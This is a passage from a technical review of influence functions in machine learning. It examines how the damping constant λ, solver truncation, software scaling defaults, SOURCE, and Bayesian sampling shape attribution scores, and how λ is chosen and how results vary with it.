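The scores predict the PBRF well and retraining poorly. The exact figures for retraining deserve little weight, because with only 20 deleted examples, unrelated quantities can easily have a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction. The −0.55 is especially doubtful, since an appendix lists −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The Spearman correlation is 0.01 in both places, so the score failed to predict retraining from scratch whichever figure is right. LeNet's low Spearman correlation with the PBRF suggests that a few deletions with large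 effects account for much of its 0.93 correlation.

The best evidence that the scores describe something about real training comes from a less prominent experiment by Bae and colleagues. They continued training multilayer perceptrons from θˢ twice, once with all the data and once without the deleted example, and used the difference between the two runs as the reference. Taking the difference removes the effect of the extra training without adding either penalty. The table compares this reference with a single run from θˢ. The scores here use the damped Hessian instead of G.

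| Dataset | Single run without the example | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Building energy use | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Clothing images | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Much of the apparent failure of influence scores thus comes from comparing them with a run that also trains the model for longer. The two runs start at the trained weights and stop after a limited time, which itself acts like a penalty on distance from those weights, so they are not a fully independent check on damping.

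### Why agreement with the PBRF cannot validate λ

Bae and colleagues also varied λ from 0.000001 to 0.5 for a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits. Raising λ reduced the solver error, because the damped matrix is better conditioned. It also reduced the linearisation error, because the weights stay closer to θˢ, where the linear approximation is accurate. A larger λ therefore brought the score closer to the PBRF, but it widened the proximity gap by moving the PBRF further from retraining.

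This happens because λ is part of the PBRF's definition, so changing λ in the score also changes the reference it is compared with. In the running example, suppose the model is linear with squared error and the change in weight is small. The scores at λ = 0.001, 0.3, 3 and 100 would then each have a correlation of 1 with their own PBRF, even though two of them give exactly opposite rankings.

High agreement with the PBRF therefore shows that the solver worked and the linear approximation held, but not that λ was right. Testing λ requires a reference that does not depend on it, such as models retrained on random subsets of the data.

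The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF better than the gradient dot product did, which shows that curvature matters for predicting the PBRF at the λ they chose. They inferred more broadly that accurate influence estimates need the Gauss-Newton matrix. But the PBRF includes that matrix by construction, and with a large enough λ, the gradient dot product would match the PBRF just as well. The LDS results for GPT-2 small are better evidence that curvature matters for attribution, because they come from retraining.

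Computing the reference can also introduce errors. Grosse and colleagues describe the PBRF objective as a noisy optimisation problem that they could not be confident of solving accurately for large models. For their 810-million-parameter model, they approximated the solution with many steps of Adam. If the score and the reference disagree at that scale, the error could therefore be in the reference.

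Researchers still use the PBRF as a reference. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues used it to study the removal of whole groups of training examples. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which can hide large effects that cancel. For each of three models, they removed 100 random groups, solved the PBRF objective for each group, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test examples. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions explain. The table compares two corrections to the sum. One multiplies the sum by a fitted factor, and the other splits the group into two clusters and fits a separate factor for each.

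| Model and dataset | Share of training data removed | λ | R² with one factor | R² with two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| ResNet9, small photographs | 1% | 0.3005 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Both corrections account for the curvature lost when the examples are removed. Using two clusters also gave slightly better results for the third model, a multilayer perceptron with λ = 0.1001. The plain sum already ranked the groups accurately, but the single factor improved its R² for all three models, so the sum predicts the order of the effects better than their size.

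These tests provide less evidence about retraining. Choi and colleagues state that they chose the PBRF as the reference over the response to the reweighted training objective, and they use the same λ in the scores and the reference. Their λ for ResNet9 is 300 times the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used for convolutional networks. A stronger penalty makes the PBRF closer to linear, so some of the high R² may come from the choice of λ.

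Reporting scores for several values of λ shows how they depend on damping. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) plots the classical influence of one training example in a toy model over the course of training, using a range of damping constants.

### The case for predicting the PBRF anyway

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is a useful target in its own right. Retraining mixes the effect of removing an example, which is the effect of interest, with the effect of training for longer. Earlier studies reduced this problem by using strong weight decay or training to convergence, but people don't normally train networks that way. The PBRF can be used without either condition. It is also well defined, so solver developers can use it to check whether a change to the algorithm made the estimate more accurate.

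They add that the main uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on predicting retraining exactly. To test this, they randomly relabelled a tenth of the examples in a small digit dataset and ranked the examples by self-influence under the PBRF. By inspecting the top 20% of the ranking, they found more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, compared with the roughly 20% they would expect to find by random inspection. Influence scores also did much better than random inspection.

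The argument about training for longer is convincing, and the experiment with two runs supports it. The mislabelling result is weaker evidence, because gradient length alone, which uses neither curvature nor λ, is also very good at finding mislabelled digits. The argument does little to justify the other two gaps. Someone who asks what a model would have done without a particular book in its training data is asking about retraining from scratch. Any influence score differs from the result of that retraining by the warm-start gap, and the proximity gap adds a further difference that grows with λ.

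Other uses of influence scores don't require predicting the result of retraining. Dixon and colleagues use the scores to choose examples for activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by modifying its internal activations as it runs. They want examples that strongly express a concept, such as toxicity. A high score suits this purpose because it means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept without changing the model's other predictions much, which is the kind of effect the PBRF describes.

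Weighting the examples by influence reduced the share of outputs that an AI judge considered toxic from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the same steering method without weights. These comparisons show that the scores are useful for steering, but not how much of the benefit comes from curvature or from the choice of λ. Dixon and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles instead of the models' training data, so the penalty protects the models' predictions on those extracts.

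Papers often define influence in terms of retraining and then compute the damped score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, introduces influence functions as estimates of the effect of removing a training example and retraining the model. A few lines later, it replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix because the Hessian may have no inverse. The damped matrix is invertible, but the resulting score is the derivative of the PBRF, and its value depends on a penalty that isn't in the opening definition.

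## Which solver settings act as damping without being called damping?

The effective damping in a paper's influence scores may differ from the λ it reports. Stopping the series approximation of the inverse Hessian early, dividing the Hessian by a scale factor and keeping only a few eigenvectors all reduce the weight of low-curvature directions, as a larger λ would. The length of the original training run has a similar effect on the results of retraining, which gives a principled way to set λ.

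### Stopping the series early

LiSSA builds the IHVP from a truncated series. Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, the first J terms with step size α multiply the query gradient's component by

[1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ).

The full series would give the damped solution, 1/(σ + λ), and its first J terms give the fraction 1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ of it.

To compare this with damping, let x = αJ(σ + λ). For large J, the fraction is close to 1 − e⁻ˣ. Adding 1/(αJ) to λ would instead leave the fraction x/(1 + x). Both fractions are close to x when x is small and close to 1 when x is large. In between, the truncated series recovers more, by up to about 30%. The truncated series therefore behaves roughly like

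1 / (σ + λ + 1/(αJ)).

The term 1/(αJ) is the implicit damping. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) gives this approximation for λ = 0, for problems in which one optimisation contains another, such as hyperparameter tuning. It credits the result to older work on spectral regularisation, which stabilises an inverse by filtering its eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues derive the version with an explicit λ for influence functions.

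The table shows a test of the approximation on the running example, with α = 0.01 and no explicit damping. Each cell lists the scores of A, B and C in that order. The LiSSA run shown earlier started from the query gradient, so it had one more term after the same number of steps.

| Terms J | Implicit damping | Truncated series | Exact inverse with λ = 1/(αJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.100, 0.634, 0.0995 | 0.099, 0.500, 0.099 |
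| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.100, 1.00, 0.952 | 0.0999, 0.909, 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.100, 1.00, 6.32 | 0.100, 0.990, 5.00 |

The approximation gives roughly the right size for every score, but it is about a fifth too low for B at 100 terms and for C at 10,000. The damped scores tie in the first two rows because the exact ranking changes at λ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

Implicit damping depends on the product of the step size α and the number of terms, so reducing α for stability can also change the scores. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 while keeping 1,000 terms raises the implicit damping from 0.1 to 1 and lowers C's score from 0.95 to 0.0995.

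The approximation is less useful when the explicit λ is large enough for the series to converge. Klochkov and Liu recommend about 2/(αλ) steps. By the formula, stopping there adds λ/2 to the damping, or 2.5 when λ is 5. But after that many steps, the series has recovered 86% of the damped solution along a direction with zero curvature, which is equivalent to raising λ from 5 to only about 5.8. Calculating the exact fraction is better in such cases.

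Conjugate gradient has no such formula, because how it filters the eigenvalues depends on the query. After two steps on the running example, B's score was 1.99, about twice its exact value. Damping can only shrink B's score, so no value of λ would reproduce this.

### A damping constant hidden in the code

Many LiSSA implementations divide the Hessian by a scale s so that the series converges, which makes the step size 1/s. A program can then apply its damping setting d in two ways. If it adds d to the Hessian before dividing, the update is

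u ← q + u − (H + dI)u/s,

and λ equals d. If it applies d outside the division, the update is

u ← q + (1 − d)u − Hu/s.

Once u has converged in this second version, it satisfies (H/s + dI)u = q. Multiplying by s gives (H + s·d·I)u = s·q. The program then divides u by s and returns (H + s·d·I)⁻¹q, so the effective damping constant is s·d.

Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017), part of the Darkon library for computing influence scores with TensorFlow, uses the second version. Its defaults are d = 0.01 and s = 10,000, so λ is 100, which completely reverses the exact ranking in the running example. For the image classifier ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu estimate a largest eigenvalue of about 270. With λ = 100, even the direction with that eigenvalue would keep only 73% of its undamped component, and a direction with curvature 1 would keep about 1%. Darkon's default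 of 10,000 steps is more than enough for the series to converge at this λ, so early stopping adds almost no further damping.

Two other packages also have separate settings for damping and scale. AllenNLP's *simple influence* documents a LiSSA implementation for language models, and PyPI's *Influence Functions for PyTorch* describes a reimplementation of Koh and Liang's method. The table shows what their defaults would mean if they use the same update as Darkon.

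| Software | Damping setting d | Scale s | s × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neosapience's Darkon | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| AllenNLP | 0.003 | 10,000 | 30 |
| PyTorch package on PyPI | 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 |

By contrast, torch-influence's *Source code for torch_influence.modules* defines its damping setting as the λ added to the Hessian and gives it no default. A user who wants Koh and Liang's λ of 0.01 can enter 0.01 in torch-influence, but entering 0.01 in Darkon, with its default scale, gives a λ 10,000 times larger.

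When the damping d is outside the division by the scale s, raising s to stop the series from diverging also raises λ. With s = 25 and d = 0.01, the series diverges if the largest eigenvalue is above about 50. Raising s to 270 would fix this for ResNet-18 but increase λ from 0.25 to 2.7. To keep λ constant, the user would have to reduce d by the same factor. A paper that uses such code therefore needs to report both settings or their product.

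### Cutting directions off instead of shrinking them

Low-rank methods such as Arnoldi drop some directions entirely. A pseudo-inverse with a threshold does the same by inverting only the eigenvalues above the threshold and setting the result to zero along every other direction.

The table compares such a hard cut-off with damping and with a truncated series. It shows how much of the undamped component each method keeps when λ, the implicit damping and the threshold are equal.

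| Curvature divided by that value | Damping | Truncated series | Hard cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

The truncated series resembles a hard cut-off along sharp directions and damping along flat ones. The last row matters most in a large network, because so many directions are flat. Suppose a million directions each have curvature λ/100 and would contribute equally to an undamped score. Damping keeps about 1% of each contribution, so together they still add as much as 10,000 undamped directions, while a hard cut-off removes them all. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' LDS fell when they projected the IHVP onto high-curvature directions.

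A hard cut-off is also sensitive to small errors near the threshold. In the running example, the third curvature is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.009 gives C its full score of 10 and a threshold of 0.011 gives it zero. Changing the damping λ from 0.009 to 0.011 lowers C's score only from 5.26 to 4.76. EK-FAC and Arnoldi only estimate the eigenvalues, so a direction can easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

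In directions where the curvature is exactly zero, damping multiplies the query gradient's component by 1/λ, a truncated series multiplies it by αJ, and the pseudo-inverse removes it. Vicol and colleagues treat the pseudo-inverse as the exact answer when a problem has many solutions, because it gives the smallest one. For the usual losses, the difference between the methods here affects only the scores of examples that did not contribute to the Gauss-Newton matrix.

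Projecting gradients to fewer dimensions can also reduce the need for damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* varied the projection size and λ together for TRAK and LoGra. The LDS became more sensitive to λ as dimensions were added, probably because the projected curvature matrix was closer to singular. TRAK did poorly at 8,192 dimensions with a small λ, but larger projections gave a higher LDS than smaller ones when λ was well chosen. The paper uses this to explain why adding dimensions could lower the LDS in the original TRAK results. Comparing projection sizes at one fixed λ therefore partly measures how well that λ suits each size.

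### Finite training has its own damping constant

Training by gradient descent also makes slow progress along low-curvature directions. Suppose a run gives one example slightly more weight from the beginning. Along a direction with constant curvature σ, let g be the component of the example's gradient, treated as constant, and let d be the resulting parameter shift per unit of extra weight. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the existing shift by 1 − ησ and adds −ηg. After K steps, the shift is

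d = −g[1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ] / σ.

This is the same truncated series, with the training run's learning rate η and number of steps K in place of the solver's, so the implicit damping is 1/(ηK). If the running example described a network trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, C's score of 0.95 would correctly predict the effect of retraining for the same 1,000 steps. The undamped score of 10 would be about ten times too large, because it describes a network trained to convergence.

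Vicol and colleagues note that the series and the training calculation agree exactly for a quadratic loss because its curvature is constant. For a neural network, they agree only if the calculation starts at a point where the gradient is zero. An ordinary training run starts far from such a point, and the curvature of the loss changes during training.

### How SOURCE derives the filter from training

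Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, turn this idea into an attribution method called SOURCE. Exact unrolled differentiation needs the parameters from every training step, which takes too much memory for most large models. SOURCE approximates it in three steps:

1. Divide the training run into a few segments and save some checkpoints from each.
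2. Average the curvature, the training gradients and the learning rate within each segment.
3. Calculate the shift that each segment produces, then the part of that shift that survives the later segments.

Within a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, SOURCE multiplies the component of the average training gradient along each eigenvector by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

This is close to 1/σ for high curvature and ηK for low curvature. Bae and colleagues show that the damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly when λ = 1/(ηK). For example, λ is 0.1 when η = 0.1 and K = 100. An ordinary damped influence score is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, except that it uses the final curvature and gradients instead of averages.

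Wang and colleagues also use this formula to set λ for ordinary influence scores. Their λ of 0.0052 for networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing corresponds to an ηK of about 190.

With more than one segment, SOURCE can also account for when an example appeared. Each later segment multiplies the earlier shift by e^(−ηKσ), which erases changes along high-curvature directions and mostly preserves those along low-curvature ones. Suppose the running example has two segments, each with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and A, B and C appear only in the first, as could happen when fine-tuning follows pretraining. Their scores are 0.1, 1.00 and 0.95 after the first segment, and effectively zero, 0.00005 and 0.86 after the second. An ordinary influence score cannot account for when an example appeared, whatever its λ.

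SOURCE removes the free choice of λ, but it relies on several assumptions about training:

- The average curvature and gradient stay constant within each segment. More segments make this more realistic but require more computation.
- The curvature and gradients at different steps are statistically independent. In practice, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so they are correlated.
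- The average learning rate is an adequate substitute for the actual schedule.
- The exponential e^(−ηKσ) is close to the exact factor (1 − ησ)ᴷ. This requires ησ to be small, so the approximation is worst along the sharpest directions.

The practical version also estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. The derivation above is for stochastic gradient descent, and Bae and colleagues give a separate extension for optimisers that rescale the gradient. The user still has to choose the number of segments and know the learning rates and number of steps, which developers of open-weight models may not have released.

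Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence scores from a single checkpoint. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and needs only one curvature estimate per segment. They tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters and found that it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for networks that had not converged.

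Other results are mixed. In Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC but a far lower one than MAGIC. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented facts, SOURCE recovered less than 35% of the relevant documents on the task where EK-FAC recovered between 45% and 70%. On a second task, no gradient-based method recovered more than 32%. The benchmark results don't contradict the LDS results, because finding a document that states a fact is a different task from predicting what happens when the model is retrained without it.

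### Damping without a Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* proposes a method that never inverts a curvature matrix but still needs a constant that acts like λ. The method samples many sets of weights near the trained weights. For each set, it records the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. The score is the negative covariance of these two losses. If they tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query.

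A set of weights θ has a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ J(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖²),

where J is the average training loss over n examples. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low training loss. The localisation strength γ keeps the samples close to the trained weights θ\*, using the same quadratic penalty as the proximal objective behind damping.

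For a quadratic loss with its minimum at θ\*, the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹. If the two losses change linearly over the sampled region, their covariance is

qᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹g = (1/(nβ)) · qᵀ(H + (γ/(nβ))I)⁻¹g.

This is a damped influence score with λ = γ/(nβ), multiplied by 1/(nβ). With n = 10,000, β = 1 and γ = 100, λ is 0.01. If the dataset grows to 100,000 examples while β and γ stay the same, λ falls to 0.001. Comparing values of γ across experiments is therefore misleading unless n and β are also the same.

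Sampling can also add implicit damping. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to gradient steps so that the weights explore the region instead of settling at a minimum. For the quadratic loss, if a run starts at θ\* and takes T steps of size ε, the variance along a direction with curvature σ reaches about 1 − exp(−εT(nβσ + γ)) of its final value. This fraction has the same form as the one for a truncated series, so a short run acts roughly as if γ were larger by 1/(εT), and its scores underweight flat directions.

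On real networks, the sampled losses also reflect changes in curvature that a single Hessian cannot capture, so γ/(nβ) only approximates the equivalent λ. The LDS remained stable over a wide range of hyperparameter values in the paper's tests, which suggests that the choice may not need to be precise. But the researchers acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to choose β and γ, even though both help define what the method estimates.

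## How is the damping constant chosen, and how far do results move with it?

There is no standard value for the damping constant λ. Published values for EK-FAC alone range from 10⁻¹² to 0.01. Researchers choose λ in five main ways: as a small fixed number, as a fraction of the mean eigenvalue, as the eigenvalue at some quantile, from the length and learning rate of the training run, or by comparing several values against retrained models. The choice of λ can change the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by a factor of three.

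### The same number can mean different amounts of damping

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the eigenvalues. In the running example, λ = 0.001 is a tenth of the smallest curvature, and C keeps 91% of its undamped score. Dividing the training loss by 1,000 would leave its minimum and the undamped ranking unchanged but shrink the curvatures from 100, 1 and 0.01 to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. With the same λ, C would keep only 1% of its score and fall below B.

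Differences of this size are common because some programs sum the loss over the n training examples and others average it. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that TRAK's software adds λ to the curvature of the summed loss. A λ reported for that software is therefore n times larger than the equivalent λ for an average loss. For example, *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 0.5 with a summed matrix for D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK for diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step. On its dataset of 5,000 paintings, this corresponds to λ = 0.0001 for an average loss.

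The choice of damping constant also depends on the type of curvature matrix. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix by 10, but it multiplies the empirical Fisher by 100 because that matrix contains products of two gradients.

The same λ can have a different effect on two sets of weights that compute the same function. In the two-weight network y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with x = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the non-zero eigenvalue of G is 2 for squared error. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves every output the same but raises that eigenvalue to 100.01, so the same λ is about fifty times smaller relative to the eigenvalue.

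Even a tiny λ can therefore matter. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) makes the same point with a simplified model of K-FAC training, in which even a numerically small damping constant dominates the behaviour of sufficiently small components. The effect of λ = 0.001 depends on both the eigenvalues and the scaling of the loss.

### Values and rules in use

The table lists values from papers and software. The values for *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* are the defaults it took from the papers that introduced each method. For Darkon, the value is the default damping multiplied by the default scale.

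| Source | Method | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | EK-FAC | 10⁻¹² |
| *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* | TRAK, before tuning | 10⁻⁹ |
| *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* | EK-FAC, before tuning | 10⁻⁸ |
| *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* | EK-FAC | 0.01 |
| *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* | TRAK | 0 |
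| *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* | Explicit inverse, last layer only | 0.00001 |
| *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* | LiSSA and LoGra | 0.001 |
| *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* | Conjugate gradient | 0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues | D-TRAK, summed loss | 0.5 |
| Klochkov and Liu | LiSSA | 5 |
| Darkon | LiSSA | 100 |
| Yu and colleagues | TRAK | 10⁻⁶ × mean diagonal entry |
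| Yu and colleagues | LoGra | 0.001 × mean eigenvalue of each layer |
| Grosse and colleagues | EK-FAC | 0.1 × mean eigenvalue of each layer |

The smallest fixed values only keep the inversion numerically stable. Park and colleagues recommended no damping for TRAK, arguing that random projection already regularises, so the diffusion study's default was the smallest value that worked numerically. Yu and colleagues used an even smaller value, 10⁻¹², but it may not be negligible relative to the eigenvalues of their empirical Fisher, many of which were probably tiny after long fine-tuning.

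Two damping settings for LoGra use the number 0.001, but one sets λ to 0.001 and the other sets λ to 0.001 times the mean eigenvalue. The two differ unless the mean eigenvalue is 1.

Setting λ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue keeps it in proportion to the eigenvalues, and doing this for each layer also accounts for differences between layers. *Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* (2024), which trains networks to manage financial risk, found that the largest eigenvalues differed in magnitude across parameter blocks and proposed damping that adapts to each block.

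However, the mean also depends on how many flat directions a layer has. If the running example gained seven parameters that affect nothing, and so have zero curvature, the mean eigenvalue would fall from 33.67 to 10.10. Grosse and colleagues' rule would then lower λ from 3.4 to 1.0, although the data and the model's behaviour had not changed.

A quantile rule sets λ to a quantile of the eigenvalues, such as the median, which is 1 in the running example. This rule also adjusts to the scale of the loss. But if more than half the eigenvalues are zero, as in many large networks, the median is zero and provides no damping.

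The value implied by the training run, λ = 1/(ηK) for K steps at learning rate η, has a clearer justification because it approximates how far training could move the parameters along flat directions. It also scales automatically with the loss. Dividing the loss by 1,000 and multiplying the learning rate by 1,000 produces the same run of gradient descent, and λ falls by a factor of 1,000, as do the curvatures. However, using the rule requires knowing the training settings, and it does not apply directly to optimisers such as Adam.

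Tuning on retrained models tests the scores themselves, but it takes far more computation. For each benchmark of small photographs, the diffusion study trained 500 models, five for each of 100 random subsets. Someone with enough computing power to do this might not need influence scores. The study describes tuning λ this way as infeasible in most applications.

### How much the results change

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* is the broadest study of these settings. It tested influence functions with an explicit inverse, conjugate gradient and LiSSA, along with TRAK, LoGra and TracIn. The models were a multilayer perceptron on handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 on two classes of small photographs, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Each test varied one or two settings, kept the others at their defaults, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models.

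For conjugate gradient, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Part of the gain may come from a more accurate solve, because the default was only ten steps with no convergence test, and a larger λ brings the solver closer to its solution in the same number of steps. The experiment therefore shows that λ matters for this method as people use it, but not how much scores from an exact solve would improve. The study also used only fifty models, fewer than the 100 to 500 that Park and colleagues found necessary for a stable LDS, so its smaller differences are less reliable.

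The best settings varied across models and datasets, and methods that project gradients needed more careful tuning of λ as the number of dimensions grew. Computing scores after five passes over the data worked best for the digit network but poorly for the ResNet-9. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question. A fixed λ could contribute, because gradients shrink as a network fits its training data. This also shrinks the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher, so the same λ damps more strongly.

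Studies of image generators have found similar sensitivity. *GUDA* (2026) tested the Diffusion Attribution Score, which estimates how much removing a training image would change a generator's predictions. The method identified the same top group of training images as the reference in 71.6% of cases with λ = 0.01 but only 29.3% with λ = 0.1. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 made little difference, so in this case too much damping did more harm than too little.

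The diffusion study found that TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when λ was too small, whereas EK-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. The form of the curvature matrix probably explains the difference. With 5,000 training images and 32,768 projected dimensions, TRAK's matrix has at least 27,768 eigenvalues of zero, so inverting it without damping is numerically unstable. EK-FAC combines two small matrices for each layer and measures the curvature along every resulting direction, which avoids this shortage of non-zero eigenvalues.

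Lu and colleagues varied both λ and the projection size in a study of how to credit groups of images to contributors, such as the 258 artists behind a set of Post-Impressionist paintings or the 100 brands in a set of product photographs. For TRAK and D-TRAK, the LDS depended strongly on λ but hardly changed between 4,096 and 32,768 dimensions. This is a reason to test values of λ before storing larger gradients when resources are limited.

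The evidence on projection size is mixed, however. In the diffusion study, using fewer than 32,768 dimensions noticeably lowered TRAK's best LDS. Lu and colleagues' tasks may have been too hard to show such an effect. They were to predict how retraining would change the aesthetic quality or diversity of a generator's images, which the training loss does not measure directly. In supplementary comparisons on these two datasets, with subsets of 25% and 75% of contributors, D-TRAK's LDS ranged from −0.23 to 0.12. Those comparisons used the λ of 0.5 from the paper that introduced D-TRAK, so tuning λ to the new datasets might have improved the results.

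Not every method is so sensitive. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* measured how well its scores predicted the effect of removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. The accuracy of its main estimator, which adds a correction for interactions between examples, was almost constant as λ rose from 0.005 to 0.1. That is only a 20-fold range, compared with the 100-fold range behind the conjugate gradient result.

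### Choosing λ without retraining

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* also proposes a way to choose λ using only the trained model. The method starts from the empirical Fisher matrix F and the query gradient q, and defines three quantities, for k = 1, 2 and 3:

t_k = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFq = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·q)² / (σᵢ + λ)ᵏ.

Here σᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of F. The indicator is

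ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

The indicator always lies between 0 and 1. To choose λ, the procedure averages the indicator over a sample of queries at each candidate value and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

The indicator measures how unevenly the damped inverse treats different directions. It is the mean of the multiplier 1/(σ + λ) divided by its root mean square, with each direction weighted by σ(u·q)²/(σ + λ). The indicator is close to 1 when λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, because all directions then receive nearly the same multiplier, and it can be close to 0 when a few flat directions receive very large multipliers. At 0.5, the standard deviation of the multipliers is about 1.7 times their mean.

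The derivation replaces the LDS with a smoother version, the ordinary Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs over all possible subsets of a given size. Apart from constants, this correlation is r/√t₂, where r is the covariance between the predictions and the retrained outputs, and t₂ is the variance of the predictions. Differentiating with respect to λ brings in t₃. The researchers then prove that increasing λ raises the correlation whenever

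r / √(o·t₁) > t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

The right side is the indicator. The left side can't be computed without retraining, because both r and o depend on how much each training example changes the output on average across retrained models. The procedure in effect replaces the left side with 0.5.

That replacement is unproven. The inequality is also only a sufficient condition, so when it fails, the correlation may be rising or falling. The researchers do prove that a little damping is better than none under certain assumptions. The main ones are that query gradients resemble training gradients, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small enough, and the undamped predictions already correlate positively with the retrained outputs. The remaining support is empirical. The LDS usually rose to a single peak as λ increased, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well as 0.5.

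In the running example, the indicator behaves very differently for two queries. The table treats the curvatures as eigenvalues of F.

| λ | Indicator for query (10, 1, 0.1) | Indicator for query (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

The first query follows the pattern of a typical training gradient, with components equal to the square roots of the curvatures. Its indicator rises steadily, and the rule selects λ = 2. The second query has an unusually large component in the flattest direction. Its indicator fluctuates around 0.5, and the rule would select λ = 0.01 from these six values. The example exaggerates the irregularity because it has only three eigenvalues, but it shows why the rule depends on queries resembling the training data.

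Tests of the rule covered six settings: logistic regression on handwritten digits with and without projection, a multilayer perceptron on digits with two projection sizes, the ResNet-9, and a transformer trained on piano music. The selected λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the theory covers only influence functions based on the empirical Fisher.

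For comparison, λ was also set to the eigenvalue at the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% quantile, but no single quantile worked well in every setting. This suggests that the query gradients contain information useful for choosing λ that the eigenvalues alone do not. The selection tests included no text model, so it is uncertain how well the 0.5 threshold would work for a large language model.

### Why moderate damping can help

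Damping improves predictions even though it suppresses low-curvature directions, which contain useful information. Wang and colleagues found that removing those directions lowered the LDS. But the estimated inverse is also least reliable there, so damping can reduce the errors by more than it reduces the information.

Zhu and Cangelosi bound the error that EK-FAC introduces into a damped IHVP. If the true and estimated matrices have the same eigenvectors, the error is at most the length of the query gradient times the largest difference between 1/(σ + λ) and 1/(σ̂ + λ), where σ and σ̂ are the true and estimated eigenvalues. If the third curvature in the running example is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.001, the difference for that eigenvector is 1/(0.001 + λ) − 1/(0.01 + λ).

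| λ | Correct multiplier | Estimated multiplier | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 900% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 90.9 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 9.90 | 9% |

Raising λ to 0.1 shrinks the correct multiplier by a factor of 11 but the relative error by a factor of 100. The third direction's remaining contribution is therefore small but fairly accurate. Raising λ much further would remove more of the useful part with little gain in accuracy, which is consistent with the single peak in the LDS. In practice, EK-FAC's eigenvectors are also inaccurate, so its total error can exceed this bound.

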